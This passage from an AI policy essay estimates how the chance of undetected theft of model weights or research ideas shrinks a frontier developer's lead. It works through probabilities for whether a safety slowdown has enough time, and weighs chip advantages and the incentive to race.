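A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Weather forecasters can check this every day. A developer that estimates an 18% chance of an undetected theft may never learn whether one happened, so nobody can calibrate that estimate directly.

Several of the estimate's inputs can be checked, though. Suppose a panel predicts that a red team has a 15% chance of reaching the weights in any one exercise. Over 20 exercises, at one or more developers, the panel should expect about three successes. If there are eight, its estimate was almost certainly too low, since a true rate of 15% would produce eight or more less than one time in 100. Forecasters can also predict how many dummy copies the security staff will notice, or how long the next intruder the staff find will have been inside. Accurate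 predictions would be a reason to trust a forecaster's estimate of *q* or *s*, although a real state may behave differently from a red team.

Questions about public events are a poorer test. In May 2022 Metaculus asked whether the weights of Meta's 175-billion-parameter model OPT would become public through a leak or hack by the start of 2023. The 57 forecasters gave it 1%, and it didn't happen. About two months after the question closed, somebody leaked Meta's next major language model, LLaMA. The 1% may still have been reasonable, and one question can't settle that. But the question covered only public releases, so if a spy service had secretly copied OPT in 2022, the answer would still have been no and the forecasters would have received the same good score.

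Developers should keep each estimate with its date and inputs so they can score it later, because some thefts come to light only after years. Historians identified one of the Los Alamos spies only in 2019. The scoring has to allow for a bias toward high estimates, because later evidence can confirm a theft but can almost never rule one out. If only confirmed thefts count, a forecaster who always predicted theft will look the most accurate.

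## How much a possible theft should reduce an assumed lead

A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to match the developer's current capability. If, on 1 December 2026, the closest Chinese company would need until 1 June 2027 to match the imaginary developer's best model, the developer has a six-month lead.

Some safety plans use a developer's lead to make time for safety work. The developer slows down, checks and fixes its models, and speeds up again before anyone overtakes it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead might spend six months of that lead on safety, though he added that this might turn out to be futile.

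If rivals keep their pace, a developer that stops completely loses a month of lead every month, and one that works at half speed loses half a month. Many delays shorten a lead by much less than the length of the delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that this six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. By the same method, making developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to build better ones would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

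People also disagree about how much time safety work needs. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks the work will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore wants an international agreement. If China refuses, Lifland's fallback is to develop AI as slowly as possible without losing. That would use up nearly the whole lead, so overestimating it even slightly could ruin the plan.

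### How big the gap looks today

Most public estimates of the lead compare the best closed American models with the strongest open-weight models, because those are Chinese and anyone can test them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looks up when a closed model first reached an open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

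The size of the gap depends on the date of the comparison and the choice of index. The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since because nobody has released a better open model. Moonshot had started selling access to the model 12 days earlier, and counting from then would make the gap 52 days. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) cites a different index, on which the model scored 55 at its launch, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

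Other tests show longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026 on its general index. Its *Open-weight models* also lists an October result for hacking skills, where the best open model was six to seven months behind. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. A likely reason for the difference is that developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen.

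*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-month lead is therefore a reasonable input for the worked example, but three months would also be reasonable.

### Released and unreleased models

The test results all compare public models, but a safety plan depends on the best models each side has, released or not. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose the imaginary developer's internal model is four months ahead of its public one, and its rival releases everything within a month. If the public gap is three months, the real gap would be six. If instead the rival holds models back, the real gap could be zero.

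Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the world can't see what happens inside AI laboratories, and proposes that they publish figures such as how much of their research AI does. These figures would help outsiders judge how far American labs have progressed, but nobody has proposed a way to get them from a rival that wants to hide its progress.

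The public gap can already include the effects of a theft. If a Chinese company had secretly used stolen weights to improve its released models, the theft would already have shortened the measured gap, and deducting for it would count it twice. The deduction is for a copy that a state keeps to itself, which leaves the public gap unchanged.

### Why the average lead is misleading

Suppose the imaginary developer has a lead of six months and a plan that needs four. If a rival already holds the weights, the lead that remains, called the residual lead, is one month. In the middle case, the chance of an undetected theft is 18%. The expected lead is the average of the two possible leads, weighted by their probabilities:

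0.82 × 6 + 0.18 × 1 = 5.1 months

The plan needs four months, and the developer's lead is either six months or one, so the plan has an 82% chance of having enough time. The 5.1-month figure is an average of the two possible leads, so the fact that it exceeds four months doesn't show that the plan will work.

The table adds the low and high cases. Its last column also allows for a theft after the slowdown begins.

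| Chance that a state already has the weights | Expected lead | Chance of having four months | Chance after allowing for a new theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5.8 months | 96% | 92% |
| 18% | 5.1 months | 82% | 74% |
| 54% | 3.3 months | 46% | 34% |

With these inputs, the expected lead stays at four months or more until the chance of theft passes 40%. A planner who looked only at the average would therefore approve a plan with a 40% chance of failing.

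An average lead is useful when every month is worth about the same, as it might be for a company's profits, but safety work often needs a minimum amount of time. If a developer needs four months to build and test a way of monitoring its models, one month gives it an unfinished monitor. A plan that depends on such work should therefore state the probability of having enough time.

The same applies to uncertainty about the lead itself. Suppose that without a theft, the lead is equally likely to be three, six or nine months. The average is still six months, and the expected lead after allowing for theft is still 5.1 months. But the developer now has its four months only if nobody stole the weights and the lead is at least six months. The probability of both is 55% (0.82 × 2/3).

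A developer can also start from how sure it needs to be that it has enough time for a slowdown. If it knows it has a six-month lead barring theft, and wants to be 90% sure of having four months, it would need to get its chance of an undetected theft down to 10%. If it can't, it could plan for a shorter slowdown or try to negotiate one that its rivals join.

### Theft during the slowdown

So far the 82% covers only thefts that have already happened. A slowdown gives attackers four more months to steal the same model. At the middle case's 28% a year, the chance that one of them succeeds in that time is

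1 − 0.72^(4/12)

or about 10%. The developer must avoid both an old theft and a new one, and 0.82 × 0.90 is about 74%.

The 10% includes thefts that the developer would discover, because discovering a theft doesn't recover the copy. So even a developer that knew its weights hadn't been stolen as of the first day of the slowdown would have only about a 90% chance of getting through it without a theft.

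This slightly overstates the danger. If a thief needs a month to catch up, a theft in the last month comes too late to matter. Counting only thefts in the first three months raises the 74% to 76%.

A slowdown may also change how often thefts happen. If the developer announces one, foreign spies learn from the announcement that the current model will stay at the frontier for a while, which makes it a better target. But the developer can spend part of the time on security. Amodei said that Anthropic delayed for six weeks mainly to improve the protection of the next model's weights and its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). He added that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. If better security halved the imaginary developer's yearly risk to 14% from the first day, its chance of having four months would rise from 74% to 78%.

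### A stolen model ages only if its developer moves on

Suppose a rival six months behind steals the developer's best model on 1 December. If the developer continues at its usual pace, the copy will be six months out of date by June. The rival's own research would have reached about the copy's level by then anyway. Unless the rival can improve the copy or steal the next model, it gains six months of use but no lasting advantage.

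If the developer pauses until June instead, the stolen copy will still be as good as the developer's best model. The rival can use the pause to learn to run the copy, remove its safeguards and build on it. So the same theft does more damage to a plan that relies on pausing than to one that relies on staying ahead by moving fast.

Stolen copies of older models can also reduce the lead. Suppose that on top of the 18%, there is a 5% chance that a state holds only the previous flagship, which is three months behind. That state is at most three months from catching up, which is less than the four months the plan needs. The chance of having four months falls from 82% to 77%, even before allowing for thefts during the slowdown.

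### What sets the residual lead

The one-month residual lead is a guess. It is more than zero because a laboratory's strength depends not only on the quality of its model but also on how many copies it can run, how well its staff can use them and how quickly it can build the next model. If only model quality mattered, the residual lead would be close to zero on the day the files arrived.

Running a model for the public takes a lot of computing power. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it launched its own model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. A spy service running a stolen model for a few hundred hackers needs far fewer chips than a company with millions of customers.

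Engineering skill is probably a small obstacle for China. Its companies already build and run models a few months behind the best American ones, and their engineers could quickly get a stolen model working if the state brought them in. A country without such companies could take much longer. Either country would also lack some of what the original laboratory uses with the model, such as the software that lets it carry out long tasks. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories may pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback, which a thief working in secret would not have.

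If an intruder copies every new model, the developer can't regain its lead by building better ones. It stays ahead only for as long as it takes to copy the files out and set them up, perhaps a few weeks.

### Does an advantage in chips preserve the lead?

American companies and officials often argue that China is behind mainly because it lacks computing power. Chhabra (2025) testified to the US Senate for Anthropic that access to advanced chips and chip-making tools is the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In an essay on how the competition might look in 2028, Anthropic describes computing power as the most important ingredient of frontier models and says democracies have a substantial lead in it.

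This view is strongest when the danger is that a rival will overtake the developer. Stolen weights let a rival match the developer, but to overtake it the rival has to train a better model. A rival with a quarter of the developer's chips would need a year for a training run that takes the developer three months.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* gives growth rates that allow a rough estimate of how far a shortage of chips would set a rival back. The computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Methods have also improved, so that the same chips achieve what about three times as many would have achieved a year earlier. Together that is a 15-fold gain each year, or a fivefold gain about every seven months. So a rival with the developer's methods but a fifth of its computing power would be about seven months behind with its next model, assuming that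 capability depends only on computing power and methods combined in this way.

China's best models are only months behind despite the American advantage in hardware, which is evidence against relying on chips. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing power it used. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But if American companies don't need record-breaking training runs to reach the frontier, Chinese companies may not either.

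A government can also pool its companies' chips and buy smuggled ones. The stolen model could help make up for the remaining shortage by finding ways to train its successor with less compute. This effect could be large if AI is already doing much of the research at leading laboratories, as Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

How much protection chips give therefore depends on what the plan has to prevent. They do little to stop a state from using a stolen model for hacking, so the remaining lead there may be a few weeks. They do more to stop it from automating AI research on a large scale or training a better model, so a lead of several months seems plausible for those uses.

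A plan that needs four months can still work after a theft only if the residual lead is at least four months. Raising the residual lead from one month to three increases the expected lead from 5.1 months to about 5.5, but the plan still fails if a theft has happened. If the developer thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a shortage of chips would hold a thief back for at least four months, its chance of having enough time rises from 82% to about 87%, ignoring new thefts.

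### Stolen research ideas

A rival can also shorten the lead by stealing research ideas, which RAND calls "algorithmic insights". RAND argues that these can be worth more than any single model, because they can improve several generations of the thief's own models.

RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. If a rival had stolen this method before its inventors published it, the rival could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more useful, even without stealing a model.

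Insights are also harder to protect than weights. An important idea can fit into a few sentences, so limiting how fast data can leave the network doesn't prevent it from leaking. The experts RAND consulted said some of the most valuable ideas in AI could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. They considered human sources, including employees who reveal things by accident, the most serious threat.

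Anthropic evidently thinks its ideas are worth protecting. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could speed up other developers.

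RAND does not estimate how much time a stolen idea saves, but the growth rates it reports allow a rough estimate. If methods improve threefold a year and computing power fivefold, methods account for about 40% of overall progress. A rival that stole six months' worth of new methods would therefore gain about 2.4 months. The developer's six-month lead would shrink to 3.6 months, less than its plan needs, even if the rival had not stolen the weights.

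If the developer thinks there is a 30% chance of such a leak, independent of weight theft, its 82% falls to 57%. The two are probably linked, because the same spy could steal both, and RAND notes that the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. If the leak happened mostly in cases where the weights were also stolen, the figure would be closer to 82%.

The true saving could be smaller if the rival lacks enough chips, data or skilled engineers to use the ideas in a model of its own, or if it was about to discover the same thing itself. RAND observes that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might give one for years.

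Good methods saved DeepSeek a lot of computing power, but it still needed a large supply of chips to develop and use them. RAND cites reports that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several tests after training with about a tenth of the computing power. DeepSeek put the cost of the final V3 training run at $5.6 million, but that excluded earlier experiments, and analysts have estimated the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

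If Kaplan is right that algorithms now account for most progress, the 40% figure is too low, and six months' worth of stolen methods would save a rival more than three months. A developer that reduces its assumed lead only for the chance of weight theft could therefore be leaving out the larger deduction, the one for stolen methods.

### Would assuming a theft make things worse?

Some people may object that these calculations will encourage the wrong behaviour. A company that thinks China may already have its best model could decide that slowing down is pointless and race ahead. It could also decide that there is no reason to pay for security after a theft.

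The worry about racing has some historical support. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, years earlier than the CIA expected, and only about five months later President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. A developer that believes its model has been stolen also has a reason to keep advancing, since the stolen copy becomes outdated only when the developer builds better models.

In the middle case, with an 18% chance of theft, a four-month slowdown still has about a 74% chance of getting the time it needs. In the high case the chance is 34%, which makes the same plan a bad bet. Even then, the developer has alternatives to racing. It can choose a plan that needs less time, press for an agreement with its rivals, or do the most important safety work first. With a residual lead of one month, it has that month for safety work whether or not a rival already holds the weights.

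Racing can also backfire, because an intruder who is still in the network could steal each better model too.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers need to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the American advantage is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. Whether the advantage is big enough depends on how long the precautions take. A six-month lead leaves room for a one-month delay in all three cases, unless a new theft follows, but a four-month delay is much riskier.

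Security would still matter even if a state certainly had the current weights, because the state would not yet have the weights of the next model, which the developer has not trained, or the ideas that would go into it. Protecting these would let the developer rebuild its lead. A high estimate of past theft also suggests that the existing defences are weak, which is a reason to spend more on them.
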